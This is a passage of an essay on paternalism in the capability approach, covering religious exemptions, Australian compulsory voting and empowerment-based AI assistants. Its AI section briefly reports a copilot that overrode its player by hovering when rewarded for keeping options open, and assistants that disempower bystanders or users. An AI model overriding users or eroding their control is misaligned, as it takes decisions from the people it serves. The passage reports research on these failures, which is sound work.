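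A government often doesn't need to be sure whether a woman's refusal is free. If it offers childcare or a safe place to stay to a woman who is happy as she is, she can decline, and the government has wasted some money and perhaps irritated her. But if it assumes a frightened woman's refusal is free and offers nothing, she remains trapped. So when a survey leaves doubt, officials have good reason to make the offer, as long as they are prepared to accept a refusal.

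## Whether protecting capabilities ends in requiring functionings, 2014 onwards

An official who offers a frightened wife a safe place to stay, and leaves if she declines, is treating capability as the goal. Nussbaum and Sen want governments to do this as a rule and to require particular functionings only as an exception. In March 2014 *Economics and Philosophy* published two papers that questioned whether this arrangement would hold. Claassen (2014) argued in *Capability Paternalism* that the exceptions may become so numerous that they defeat the rule. Ian Carter (2014) found traces of paternalism in the rule itself in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*

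Claassen counts a government as paternalist to the extent that it promotes particular functionings instead of the matching capabilities. This covers more than interfering with people for their own good. A law requiring citizens to vote would count even if its purpose were to keep elections going for everybody's benefit, not to improve the lives of reluctant voters.

### Five reasons for requiring a functioning

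Claassen derived five categories from Nussbaum's statements about exceptions. He thinks anyone who makes capabilities the goal will find it more or less impossible to avoid promoting functionings in these cases. Each category has examples in religious and cultural life.

Suppose a Muslim woman kept the Ramadan fast all her life but now has advanced dementia and no longer knows what month it is. Her carers should feed her during the day, because she no longer has the capacity to choose to fast. She needs nourishment whatever she once believed, but her earlier choices are a good guide to the form it should take, so the food should still be halal.

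People acquire many abilities only by using them, which is one reason why governments make children go to school. The same reason can apply to adults. The Netherlands, for example, requires many immigrants to learn Dutch and pass an examination. A woman who moves there to marry, and whose neighbours all speak her own language, may see no need to learn Dutch. But without it, she may be unable to deal with an employer or a court on her own if she later wants to.

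Health supports other capabilities. The Christian Science church, for example, teaches healing through prayer. A member who declines treatment for diabetes may lose her sight, and with it her ability to read, travel alone and do her job. A government that wants to protect those abilities has a reason to get her treated, even if it has no opinion on how healthy people should be.

Monks in some Catholic orders take a solemn vow of poverty, after which church law no longer lets them own anything. Being able to hold property is on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, so a government might want to stop monks from giving it up for good. It can do this without forbidding the vow, because a monk who leaves the order can still open a bank account under civil law, like anyone else.

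Some capabilities depend on other people taking part. Jewish communal prayer requires ten adults, and in Orthodox congregations they must be men. If a village has exactly ten Orthodox men and one stops coming, the other nine cannot hold the full service, even though nobody has forbidden it.

No liberal government would force a tenth man to attend synagogue so that his nine neighbours could hold communal prayers. Without him they lose something that Nussbaum's list protects, but the list also protects his freedom of conscience. A real reason for requiring a functioning can therefore be outweighed by other considerations.

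### How the exceptions spread

Claassen warns that some of the categories have an "expansionary dynamic". If governments followed them wherever they led, they would promote functionings so widely that the promise to treat this as an exception would be empty. Incapacity is unlikely to have this effect, since most adults can make their own choices. Surrender covers only choices that are difficult or impossible to reverse. Training, support and participation are harder to contain, because one can find an argument of each kind for almost anything that believers decline:

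| What someone declines | Training | Support | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Reading fades without practice | Literate people find work more easily | Evening classes close without students |
| Voting | People learn about politics by taking part | Voters can defend their other rights | Elections mean little if hardly anyone votes |
| Company | A recluse may lose his ease with others | Friends help in illness | Clubs need members |
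| Play | Games and instruments take practice | Rest protects health | A team needs players |
| Medical care | Patients learn to manage an illness by doing it | Healthy people can do more of everything | Some vaccines protect a town only if most people accept them |

None of these arguments is foolish, but an official who accepted all of them would have some reason to concern himself with nearly every part of a citizen's life, and could truthfully say that he cared only about capabilities.

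Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, takes the argument about training furthest. Nussbaum applies it mainly to children, but Brune replies that people need practice throughout life, and points to adults who learned to read and write at school and lost the skill through lack of practice. He thinks people also learn by doing in many other areas, including swimming, keeping up social relationships and experiencing sexual satisfaction. On this view, a celibate monk may gradually lose the capability he has chosen not to use.

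Brune also argues that nobody can tell how far a person has developed a capability without looking at what she does. A government that wants to know whether adults can read has to ask some of them to read something. Nussbaum had faced the same difficulty when she inferred from turnout in Gujarat that people there were able to vote.

Brune traces the trouble to the two parts of a combined capability, the person's ability (*C*) and the outside opportunity (*O*). A skilled bricklayer in a Manila slum who has only plastic sheeting and corrugated metal has *C* without *O*, while someone with good materials and no skill has *O* without *C*. Since the two can vary separately, he argues, each needs its own threshold. Theorists who concentrate on *O* end up close to Rawls, who distributes rights and resources and leaves the rest to citizens. Theorists who want to develop *C* will always promote functionings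 and so face the charge of paternalism.

Brune is right that abilities fade, but it doesn't follow that governments must keep adults in practice. A hermit who comes down from his mountain after thirty years may be awkward in company for some months, but he was able to come down and can relearn what he forgot, so he has kept most of what matters. Brune's argument is stronger for skills that take years to recover or can't be recovered at all. In those cases a government can warn people what they will lose, as a doctor does before an operation that can't be undone.

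Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit had already made the argument about support into a general strategy against poverty. In *Disadvantage* (2007), they define disadvantage as a lack of genuine opportunities for secure functionings. They call a functioning "fertile" if it tends to bring others with it, and a disadvantage "corrosive" if it tends to cause others, and they want governments to concentrate on both. This is sensible advice about where to spend money, but if friendship, say, turns out to be fertile, officials have a reason to hope that people actually make friends, and to count a hermit as a failure of the policy.

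Their idea of security usefully extends the fasting example. Suppose one man fasts beside a full granary and another fasts in a district where the harvest fails one year in three. Both could eat today, so their capability sets seem to be the same, but the second man may soon go hungry against his will. Since the aim is still a genuine opportunity to eat, a government can make the food supply more reliable without asking either man to break his fast.

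### If too few people vote

Nussbaum's list includes being able to participate "effectively" in political choices. People can lose this capability while keeping the right to vote. Suppose turnout falls to 5%. Parties stop visiting most districts, the authorities close polling stations, and the winners can hardly claim to speak for the country. A woman who wants to take part can still vote, but she achieves much less by doing so. Nussbaum remarks that many citizens would pay little for the right to vote and that some would want payment for using it, yet she considers it a fundamental entitlement. So a country might guarantee everyone a valuable capability that then weakens because too few people use it.

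Compulsory voting would prevent this decay but force the Amish to do what they believe is wrong. How serious this conflict is depends on how many people would vote without being required to and how many have religious objections. Suppose elections work well if at least 60 in every 100 adults vote. If 80 would vote anyway, the government has no reason to require anybody to. If only 50 would, while 45 can't be bothered and 5 have religious objections, the government can find the 10 more voters it needs among the 45 and exempt the objectors.

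A government can exempt everyone who objects to voting on principle, as long as their share of adults is no greater than the share whose votes aren't needed. If 60% of adults must vote, it can exempt up to 40%, and the Amish are roughly one in a thousand Americans. The argument from participation shows only that enough people must vote, not that everyone must.

A county where half the adults were Amish would exceed this limit in its local elections. Even there, making them go to the polls would be an odd remedy, because people who think politics is wrong might mark their ballots at random, which would not make their neighbours' votes more effective.

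Australia has had a version of this arrangement for a century. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Electoral Backgrounder* (2025), Parliament made voting in federal elections compulsory in 1924 to raise turnout and reduce what parties spent on campaigns. Someone who doesn't vote receives a notice and can give a "valid and sufficient reason", pay a penalty of 20 Australian dollars or let a court decide. By law, a person has such a reason if she believes that abstaining is part of her religious duty. People whose religion only keeps them from going to a polling place can vote by post. An Amish citizen of Australia could therefore abstain without paying the penalty.

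Other objectors have had less success in court. In 1926 the High Court rejected the reasons of a socialist named Judd, who said that every candidate supported capitalism and that his party forbade him to vote for them. Later courts also rejected the reasons of a man who had no preference among the candidates, and of another who complained that the candidates had ignored the environment and population growth. In the Australian Capital Territory, Chief Justice Blackburn held that the legislature had not meant to protect the consciences of people who dislike voting insincerely.

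A man named Easton claimed the religious exemption from compulsory voting. Mondaq's *Could a man abstain from voting* reports his claim that he had searched for religion in his life and found it in the principles of freedom, which bound him not to vote. In 2018 the Supreme Court of New South Wales held that the exemption does not cover conscientious objection. According to the Australian Electoral Commission, the court doubted that voting could remain compulsory if people could abstain on the basis of any moral framework. The court added that the sincerity of Easton's beliefs was not the question.

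The court's concern about numbers was reasonable. If the exemption covered everyone with a moral objection, *r* might become large, and officials could hardly tell a moral objector from someone who just preferred to do something else. But this explains only why the exemption must be narrow, not why religious people should be the ones to have it.

Christopher Alger made this complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee. The committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2017) recount that he stayed away from the 2010 federal election because a prime minister had said he would not carry out his "non-core promises", and Alger could no longer tell which promises to believe. Officials rejected this reason but, by his account, told him they would have closed the matter without a fine if he had given certain religious explanations. He paid the 20-dollar fine, then argued that Australia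 had discriminated against non-religious convictions and had invaded his privacy by asking for his reasons.

Australia replied that it compels nobody to vote. A citizen must have her name marked off the list, take a ballot paper and put it in the box, but because the ballot is secret she may leave it blank. Australia added that turnout had never fallen below 90% since 1924, and that parties had to appeal to the whole electorate.

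A blank ballot would have let Alger turn up without endorsing anyone, but an Amish voter would object to taking part at all. Allowing blank ballots also weakens the argument for compulsion, since a country could report 90% turnout while half the papers were blank. The Australian argument about parties is better, because politicians can't ignore poor or discontented people who they know will be at the polling station and might vote for someone.

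Australia's compulsory voting is only a partial answer. It shows that a government can require most people to help sustain a shared practice while excusing those whom the requirement would harm most. But objectors without a religion must still attend the polls or pay a fine, and a country with high enough voluntary turnout doesn't need the arrangement.

### Thresholds, lists and responsibility

Claassen thinks that whether the exceptions stay limited also depends on how high the thresholds are, how long the list of basic capabilities is, and how society treats people who have lost a capability through their own choices.

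The height of the threshold determines how soon a government has to act. A farmer might leave school with a reading score of 100 and lose four points a year because he never opens a book. He would reach a threshold of 80 after five years but a threshold of 40 only after fifteen, and he may have taken up reading again by then. With a low threshold, the government leaves people alone for longer, but those who want help are entitled to less of it. Nussbaum describes her threshold as ample, so her theory entitles people to more help but also gives more grounds for faulting the farmer.

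A longer list of capabilities gives officials more reasons to act, and the number of reasons grows faster than the list. With four capabilities, there are 4 × 3 = 12 ways one could support another, and with ten there are 90. Most of these links may be weak, but someone could use any of them to argue for requiring a functioning in order to protect a different capability. Dropping play or relations with other species from the list would protect citizens from some interference, but it would also reduce what they can claim and disappoint the people who value those things most.

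The hardest question is about responsibility. Suppose the Christian Scientist goes blind after refusing treatment. If society owes her the same support as other blind people, taxpayers have an interest in making her accept treatment. That interest disappears if society owes her nothing because she brought the blindness on herself, but then she is left without help. Taxpayers can support her without forcing treatment on her, and the cost may be modest. If one in fifty members of her church needed support costing 10,000 a year, the average cost would be 200 a year per member. That seems a fair price for letting adults refuse medicine, though people will disagree about how much would be too much.

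It also matters how a government gets people to function in some way. It can inform them, encourage them, pay them, enrol them automatically and let them opt out, fine them or use force. A reason that justifies handing out a leaflet may not come close to justifying a fine. This makes the spread of exceptions less alarming, because arguments about training and support will often justify only the gentler measures. But gentle measures can still be insulting, as they would be if a health ministry wrote to monks every year urging them to find a partner.

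### A community that declines university

Young people in a religious community might finish secondary school at eighteen and then almost all decline to go to university because they think it encourages pride and draws people away from their families. They are adults who can choose, so the government can't justify overruling them on grounds of incapacity. They also haven't permanently given anything up, provided that universities will still admit them at thirty.

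The other three reasons all apply to some extent. University trains people to handle difficult arguments. Graduates tend to earn more, which supports many of their other capabilities. And if nobody in a country went to university, it would soon have no doctors or judges, and no universities for people who wanted to attend.

The argument from participation is weak as long as enough other people study, just as elections can work without the Amish. The arguments from training and support depend on where the threshold is set. Nussbaum asks for "an adequate education", which includes literacy and basic training in mathematics and science but is "by no means limited to" them. If "adequate" means what a good secondary school teaches, these young people are already above the threshold. If it means a degree, most adults in the world fall short of what justice requires. A government would need a very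 strong reason to set the threshold there, and wanting to change this community is not a good reason.

Responsibility for an early choice matters later in life. Suppose a man declined a place at eighteen, when everyone he respected advised him to. At thirty-five he leaves the community, or stays in it and wants to become a nurse. A government that offered student grants only to people under twenty-five would in effect be telling him to accept while young or lose the chance. A grant open at any age would protect him better and put less pressure on the young, who would otherwise have to decide before they knew what they were giving up.

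Officials could also visit the schools to explain what university involves, and they could pay for evening courses near the community's farms. Fines would be excessive. Denying other benefits to people who hadn't enrolled would be excessive too, because it would use their need for those benefits to make them study. Some parents will resent even the visits, but adults can't freely decline university if they have never heard what it is.

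### Carter on freedom whatever its content

These checks limit what governments may require, but not which opportunities they pay for. Carter finds paternalism in that choice even if nobody has to use the opportunities. Carter examines three accounts of how the value of capabilities relates to the value of functionings, and asks how much paternalism each involves.

Such accounts might differ as three officials who each build a village library could differ in their reasons. The first values the library only because people will read in it, so he has failed if nobody comes. The second values both the reading and people's freedom to decide about it, so he accepts some empty chairs but would prefer them full. The third values only the opportunity to read and doesn't mind whether anyone comes. Yet even he chose to build a library rather than a shrine, because he thinks people should be able to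 read.

The third official's attitude matches the account Carter considers the least paternalist of his three. In a passage Begon quotes, Carter writes that on this account people should have "certain specific capabilities", not "capability as such", and that selecting these capabilities still requires a list of functionings. So someone still has to judge which functionings matter, and thereby decides which options people have, even if people are always left to choose among them.

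Carter thinks that capability theorists appear to move back and forth between the accounts because they have two conflicting worries. They worry about being paternalists, which draws them towards capabilities, and about making a fetish of options by valuing them for their own sake, which draws them towards functionings. Nussbaum expresses the second worry when she says that capabilities would be pointless if nobody used them.

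Carter adds a fourth account, on which freedom also has value regardless of what it is a freedom to do. He argues that only this account would rid the capability approach of all paternalism, and that nothing within the approach gives its supporters a reason to reject this account. Begon reports that in practice a government would, as far as possible, give a disabled person the cost of an operation in cash and let her decide whether to spend it on the operation or on something else. Carter believes this treats her as an end in herself, because the value of her freedom doesn't depend on what she chooses.

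Some believers would gain much from this. In a 1975 article, Thomas Scanlon described a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thought that strangers might have a strong duty to help him eat without having an equally strong duty to help him build. Begon says that Nussbaum would want the man to be able to have both food and worship. Carter's government would give him the money for food and let him spend it on stone. The same policy would have met the complaint of the celibate taxpayer who objected to paying for other people's sexual health service, since he could have taken his share in cash.

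In an earlier book, *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter argued that a freedom with no apparent good use can still be worth having, because people can't know in advance which options will turn out to be valuable. Religious minorities have particular reason to agree, because officials have often seen no point in their practices. Another argument is that a person isn't in charge of her life if she may do only what somebody else considers worthwhile, however good that judgment is.

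Nussbaum had rejected this view of freedom eleven years earlier, when she argued against Sen that some freedoms are trivial and others bad in themselves. Another of her arguments applies directly to Carter. A person is free to do something only if others are not free to stop her, so every freedom limits somebody. A factory owner's freedom to pollute limits his neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air, and a large landowner's freedom to keep his land limits what the poor can do. Before a government can promote freedom, it has to decide which freedoms matter more, and whose.

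Carter can reply that a freedom may have some value and still be outweighed by other freedoms. This reply works for the factory but not for a husband's freedom to rape his wife, where Nussbaum is more convincing. Most people would deny that the law takes anything of value from him when it forbids this, and they would say the law is right because of what he would do to her, not because her gain in options is larger than his loss.

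She is less convincing about trivial freedoms, because she counted riding without a helmet as one and overlooked Sikhs who wear turbans. Anyone who sorts freedoms into important and trivial will sometimes make this mistake, and small religious groups are likely to suffer most from it. If a government assumed that every option has some value, it would need a reason to remove any of them, even one it saw no point in. Believers could accept that assumption, and they would not have to convince an official that their practice was important.

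It is less useful for deciding how to spend public money. Begon agrees with Carter that people should be free to function in ways that others think bad for them, but she denies that someone entitled to a choice of medical treatments is also entitled to the same sum to spend on a Stradivarius. She would offer a wide range of options within the central areas of life and no cash to spend outside them. The temple-builder would then be back in the position Scanlon described, although a government could still exempt his temple from tax and let him use his own money.

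Cash also has a practical disadvantage in unequal households. If a husband controls the family's money, a payment meant for his wife's operation may increase only his freedom, whereas he can't take the operation itself from her. People who want to protect women like her therefore have some reason to provide particular goods or services instead of cash, even though this limits recipients' choices. A woman who controls her own money may reasonably feel that the same policy treats her like a child. No general rule will suit both women, but a government could let each choose, in private, between the service and the cash.

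### One central capability

Claassen later proposed his own theory in *Capabilities in a Just Society*, which reduces the list to what people need for a single central capability. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* explains that he begins from social practices, such as a profession or a church, in which people cooperate under shared rules. A person has "navigational agency" if she can freely decide which practices to enter and leave, and can settle conflicts between them on her own terms. On his theory, governments should bring everyone up to a sufficient level of this agency and support no conception of the good beyond it.

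The idea fits many of the religious cases well. A Seventh-day Adventist whose employer requires work on Saturdays faces a conflict between two practices, and she can't settle it on her own terms if refusing means losing her job. An Amish woman who wants to leave her community but has no money and nowhere to go lacks the ability to exit. A government that used this standard would help both of them and would have no reason to care whether a monk plays games or finds a partner.

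A reviewer in Liberal Currents writes that Claassen accepts that his theory is moderately perfectionist, since it publicly endorses a liberal ideal of agency. The reviewer praises him for solving the problem of ever-growing lists but doubts that agency can be the only goal of politics. Members of a group with a long history of oppression might all have navigational agency and still be poorer and less healthy than everyone else. Citizens may also want laws against cruelty to animals, which have little to do with human agency. And a devout voter might want the government to pursue aims drawn from her faith, within ordinary liberal limits. The reviewer suspects that Nussbaum's list, which she invites other cultures to revise, may accommodate more kinds of citizen than a theory designed to be less perfectionist.

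The objection about voters is serious, although every liberal theory restricts what a majority may do for religious reasons. Claassen's own earlier argument raises a further problem. A shorter list leaves fewer capabilities to support one another, but if only one remains and it is very broad, almost everything supports it. People navigate better if they are healthy, literate, solvent and well informed about other ways of life. An official could use each of these as a reason to require a functioning, just as he could with Nussbaum's ten capabilities.

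Another problem is that people learn to make decisions by making them. A nun who enters a convent at twenty-five uses her navigational agency when she takes a vow of obedience. For the next forty years her superior settles most of the conflicts she would otherwise have settled herself, and at sixty-five she may find it hard to decide where to live or how to spend money. If the government's duty is only to ensure that she can leave and get help starting again, she can keep her vow without interference. If it must also keep her agency above a threshold, it has a reason to make her practise making decisions, and she would again have to answer to officials for her obedience.

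## AI systems: widening options or promoting outcomes, 2020–2026

Companies that build AI assistants face a similar choice to governments. An assistant that runs a household's shopping and cooking could aim to keep everyone well nourished, or to make sure everyone can eat well. On most days both aims lead to the same groceries, but they lead to different behaviour when a user fasts during Ramadan. The first assistant counts a missed lunch as a failure, so it has a reason to keep suggesting a snack at noon. The second stocks the kitchen, moves meals to before dawn and after sunset, and doesn't count the missed lunch as a failure, because the user could have eaten and chose not to.

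Since 2020, philosophers have used Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas to work out what AI systems should aim at. In the same period, computer scientists have trained AI systems to widen people's options, mostly starting from information theory rather than the capability approach.

### When an AI system helps someone

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start from Sen's capability set *Q* and add a term for social conditions, such as whether there is a library near a person's home and whether custom lets her use it. They then pick out two parts of *Q*. *Q\** contains the options that keep her at or above the threshold for every basic capability on Nussbaum's list. *M* contains the options to which she has no better alternative, judged by her own considered values. *M* can contain several very different lives, because she may value both work and family and have no common scale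 for them.

They set two conditions for any interaction with an AI system. The interaction must not empty *Q\**, and for every option in *M*, it must leave her something she values at least as much.

Suppose a man can fast or eat, fasting would take him below the threshold for nourishment, and he wants to fast. Then *Q\** contains only eating and *M* contains only fasting. If a system cuts off his food, it violates the first condition, even though he can still do what he wants. If it has him fed against his will, it violates the second. Together, the two conditions account for both losses, while each of Sen's single scores left out at least one.

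Meeting the conditions only makes an interaction permissible. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it merely lets someone do something new that she likes, such as starting music by voice without reaching for her phone. A benefit is meaningful, and counts as assistance, if it improves her basic capabilities or the best lives open to her, judged by her own values. Their example is an older person in early cognitive decline who has begun to lose track of the shopping. A system that plans affordable meals and helps with the cooking could let her keep living independently.

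Assistance can occasionally be paternalistic. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them, who wants to go uptown, absent-mindedly boards a downtown train. The other pulls him off. London and Heidari think this is justified because the friend knows what he would choose if he were thinking clearly, he is ignorant of a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the tug on his arm costs him less than the wrong train would. If any of these conditions fails, the paternalism is unjustified. They define four other failures as well:

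| Failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Limiting someone's options for her own good without meeting the four conditions | A son installs a monitor for his mother's safety, though she cares more about privacy |
| Coercion | Narrowing someone's choice by force or threats, without a right to do so | Ransomware locks a user's files until she pays |
| Deception | Steering someone's choice by controlling what she knows | A company hides how much its device records |
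| Exploitation | Using someone for another's material gain, by steering her or on unfair terms | A platform profits from use that harms the user's health |
| Domination | Having enough power over someone to make her serve one's own ends, whatever she values | The owner of a platform decides which political news its users see |

The four conditions give sensible results in the case of a fast. If a man tells his assistant in the morning that he is fasting, then at noon asks it to order lunch, it may remind him of the fast. Since it can remind him, it isn't justified in refusing the order. It could refuse if he had asked it beforehand to block all orders until sunset, because London and Heidari accept restrictions that people place on themselves, such as software that stops them from sending messages when drunk.

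Because London and Heidari's model treats a person's values as fixed, it protects people less well against losing options they don't yet want. An assistant might stop showing university courses to an Amish woman of twenty because she never looks at them. This breaks neither of the model's conditions if she stays above every threshold and has no wish to study, but she may want those courses if she leaves the church at thirty. London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists. They don't intend anyone to program it into a machine, which they warn would be difficult.

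### Auditing a medical system

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) want companies to check how their products affect the capabilities on Nussbaum's list. They repeat the comparison of fasting with starving to show that looking only at functionings gives a misleading picture of someone's life. They observe that Nussbaum describes bodily health mostly as an achievement, and prefer to define the capability as the opportunity to take responsibility for one's own health.

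Their main question for developers is what users must already have to benefit. They cite a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used American algorithm that estimated patients' health risks from past spending on their care. It rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients. Spending is a reasonable sign of illness only among people who can get care. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, had already criticised research on fair algorithms for focusing on how algorithms distribute resources while neglecting what different people can do with those resources.

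Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose patients from health records. The developers might assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which homeless patients lack. They also have to interpret gaps in the records. A patient with missing test results may have had no transport to the clinic, ignored medical advice, monitored himself carefully at home, or been fasting for Ramadan.

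In the proposed audit, developers document how they built the system, and software flags the passages that concern what users need. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages and then meet the developers to discuss changes. This seems a good way to find mistaken assumptions, but the company in the example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no trial of the audit. Health records also rarely show whether a patient who didn't eat could have eaten, which is the fact that matters most. If the company judged its programme by blood sugar alone, a patient who sent back meals that weren't halal would look the same as one whose meals never arrived.

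### Counting options in bits

Computer scientists have tried to measure people's options directly. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the states that follow. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it is the most information a line can carry. Here the actions are the message and the future is what arrives at the other end. If *A* is a sequence of actions, *S* the resulting state and *H* uncertainty measured in bits, then:

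*E* = max [ *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*) ]

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. Suppose a person can reach any of eight states at will. Before she acts, an observer is uncertain among eight possibilities, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Once the observer knows her action, no uncertainty remains, so her empowerment is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If she can reach only four states, it falls to 2 bits. If chance decides among all eight states, her empowerment is 3 − 3 = 0 bits, because her actions make no difference.

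This measure distinguishes fasting from starving, as Sen wanted. A man who can eat or abstain has two options, or 1 bit. Famine and force-feeding each leave him with one option, or zero bits.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment and tested them with real users. Other assistants usually guessed what the person wanted and helped with that. In the first experiment, a simulated person tried to reach a goal on a grid, but only the assistant could move the heavy blocks around her. When four blocks trapped her in the centre, an assistant that treated every space on the grid as a possible goal got her to the right one in 50% of 100 trials. It sometimes pushed a block onto her goal. The assistant that increased her empowerment succeeded in every trial.

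Guessing the user's goal worked better when the assistant had only two candidate goals and one was correct. Both methods then succeeded every time, but guessing took 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 for the empowerment method. When the true goal was missing from the list, guessing succeeded only 55% of the time. This should most concern users with unusual aims, because a company that lists a typical customer's likely goals may leave out keeping a fast.

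In the second experiment, twenty people played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. Each played 50 rounds with each of two automatic copilots, neither of which knew where the site was. One copilot's training included a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. Du and colleagues estimated controllability from how widely the craft's final positions varied in ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with the other. They also rated their own control higher with it (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but that difference wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

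When Du and colleagues made the bonus for keeping options open too large, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered instead. Landing would have used up the craft's options, since it could still go almost anywhere from the air.

### What people could do and what they usually do

Channel capacity is hard to compute outside simple settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) therefore uses "effective empowerment", which measures the link between a person's actions and future states for the way she actually behaves, without taking the maximum over all the ways she might behave. This is easier to learn from data, but it brings back the problem the capability approach set out to solve, which is that measuring what people do can miss what they are able to do.

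Suppose that eating lunch or skipping it is the only choice in the model:

| Situation | Lunches eaten | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food in the house, and he always fasts | None | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| No food in the house | None | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Someone feeds him whatever he does | All | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Food in the house, and he eats every other day at random | Half | 1 bit | 1 bit |

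A man who always fasts is predictable, so his actions carry no information and his effective empowerment is zero, just as it would be if he were starving. An assistant trained on this measure would get no reward for keeping his kitchen stocked, and would score better if he sometimes broke his fast. Real models include many more actions, which would shrink the effect, but they would still undercount options that people consistently decline.

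Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well people do on average at reaching their goals. Raising empowerment raises that minimum, but people already well above it may do no better. The proof assumes that goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes, which is untrue of most people and especially of members of a strict religious order.

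Their assistant did well both on the grid task, with up to ten blocks, and in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one cramped kitchen its average score was 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 39 for one that tried to infer what its partner wanted. All the partners were simulated, though, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently.

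Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part where the assistant guessed their intention wrongly. Ellis and colleagues trained a model to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To build the training examples, they took code that people had written and had a language model estimate how likely each continuation was. They kept the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, two lines with probabilities of 0.9 each would pass, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A third line with a probability of 0.5 would lower the combined probability to about 0.4, so the example would end before that line.

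Eighteen people tried this assistant and a strong alternative, and they preferred this assistant 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but they accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, it more than doubled the share of problems solved on the first attempt compared with the best alternative.

The study is small and concerns only code, but an assistant that leaves decisions to the user does something close to what Nussbaum asks of governments. The method would be hard to apply to the rest of life, because a language model's predictions are based on what most people write. If it filled in a diary, it might treat "lunch at one" as routine on a day when lunch is an important decision for the user.

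### Why more options are not always better

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take their inspiration from Sen. They measure a person's power by the goals she could attain, whatever she actually wants. If *C*(*g*) is roughly her chance of attaining goal *g*, with a discount for delay, the version they favour is:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²

Eight goals that she can attain for certain again give 3 bits. If she has only an even chance of attaining each goal, the eight together give log₂ (8 × ¼) = 1 bit. Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable options, in keeping with Wolff and de-Shalit's view that opportunities should be secure.

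When several people are involved, Heitzig and Potham give the most weight to whoever has the least power. In the simplest version of their formula, two people with 3 bits and 1 bit of power score about 0.7 together, while two people with 2 bits each score 1. This weighting should help minorities whom an assistant serving the majority might neglect. The paper is theoretical, and they leave the tests to a companion paper.

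They deliberately count all goals alike. They argue that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them. They also object that an approach like London and Heidari's needs a list of fundamental capabilities, which is difficult to compile. A believer might welcome a system whose designers haven't judged which of her aims are worthwhile, for the same reason she might welcome Carter's view that all freedom has some value.

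But a count of this kind gives voting the same weight as a ringtone. Suppose a woman can attain eight goals, including voting and attending worship. A system that took away those two and gave her eight new ringtones would leave her with fourteen goals, and her score would rise from 3 bits to 3.8. Designers could prevent this by choosing the goals carefully or giving some of them more weight, but they would then be deciding which options matter, as Nussbaum does with her list.

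Any system that maximises options has a reason to discourage commitment. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who can travel to far fewer places on holiday once they have a child, but don't want assistants to stand in the way of people having children. A vow of celibacy or obedience closes many more options than a child does, so such an assistant would have a reason to keep a novice from taking her vows. Nussbaum's approach avoids the problem because she asks governments to secure a threshold of capabilities and lets people do as they like with the rest. The equivalent for an assistant would be a rule against closing off users' important options, which would leave users free to close them themselves.

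Social pressure is harder to include. Suppose a woman can leave the house, but her husband will beat her if she does. She controls which of two distinguishable outcomes occurs, going out and being beaten or staying home unhurt, so her empowerment is 1 bit, the same as that of a neighbour whose husband doesn't mind. Heitzig and Potham's measure can capture the difference because it allows for social norms and the way people really behave. If "going out and coming home safe" is among the goals, she can't attain it, and her score falls. But somebody has to put the threat into the model, and an assistant may know as little about it as a survey interviewer who speaks only to the husband.

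*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that an assistant trained to help one user can reduce a bystander's influence over what happens to her. After the training, all the bystander's actions lead to the same future, where previously they led to different ones. If a husband owns the household's account, an assistant that carries out his wishes efficiently could have this effect on his wife.

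User satisfaction is an unreliable measure of people's options. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, finds that ordinary conversations have a real potential to disempower users. It warns that systems trained for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's power in the long run. Someone who lets an assistant settle every difficult question may be pleased with each answer but gradually lose the habit of deciding. The study's suggestion that assistants could check in with users from time to time seems reasonable, as long as a user who is happy to rely on advice, from a machine or a priest, can say so and be left alone.

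### Children and people in crisis

The case for leaving choices to users assumes that they can make them, and London and Heidari restrict their model to competent adults. Developers set similar limits. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic instructs its Claude models to respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview. When a legal activity endangers only the person who asks about it, Claude should generally favour that person's autonomy. It should also care about users' long-term wellbeing and avoid encouraging reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. This test resembles London and Heidari's distinction between considered values and passing preferences. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also leaves most personal choices to adults but forbids the models to encourage self-harm. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles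 for teenagers that put their safety first, even when this conflicts with other aims such as free access to information.

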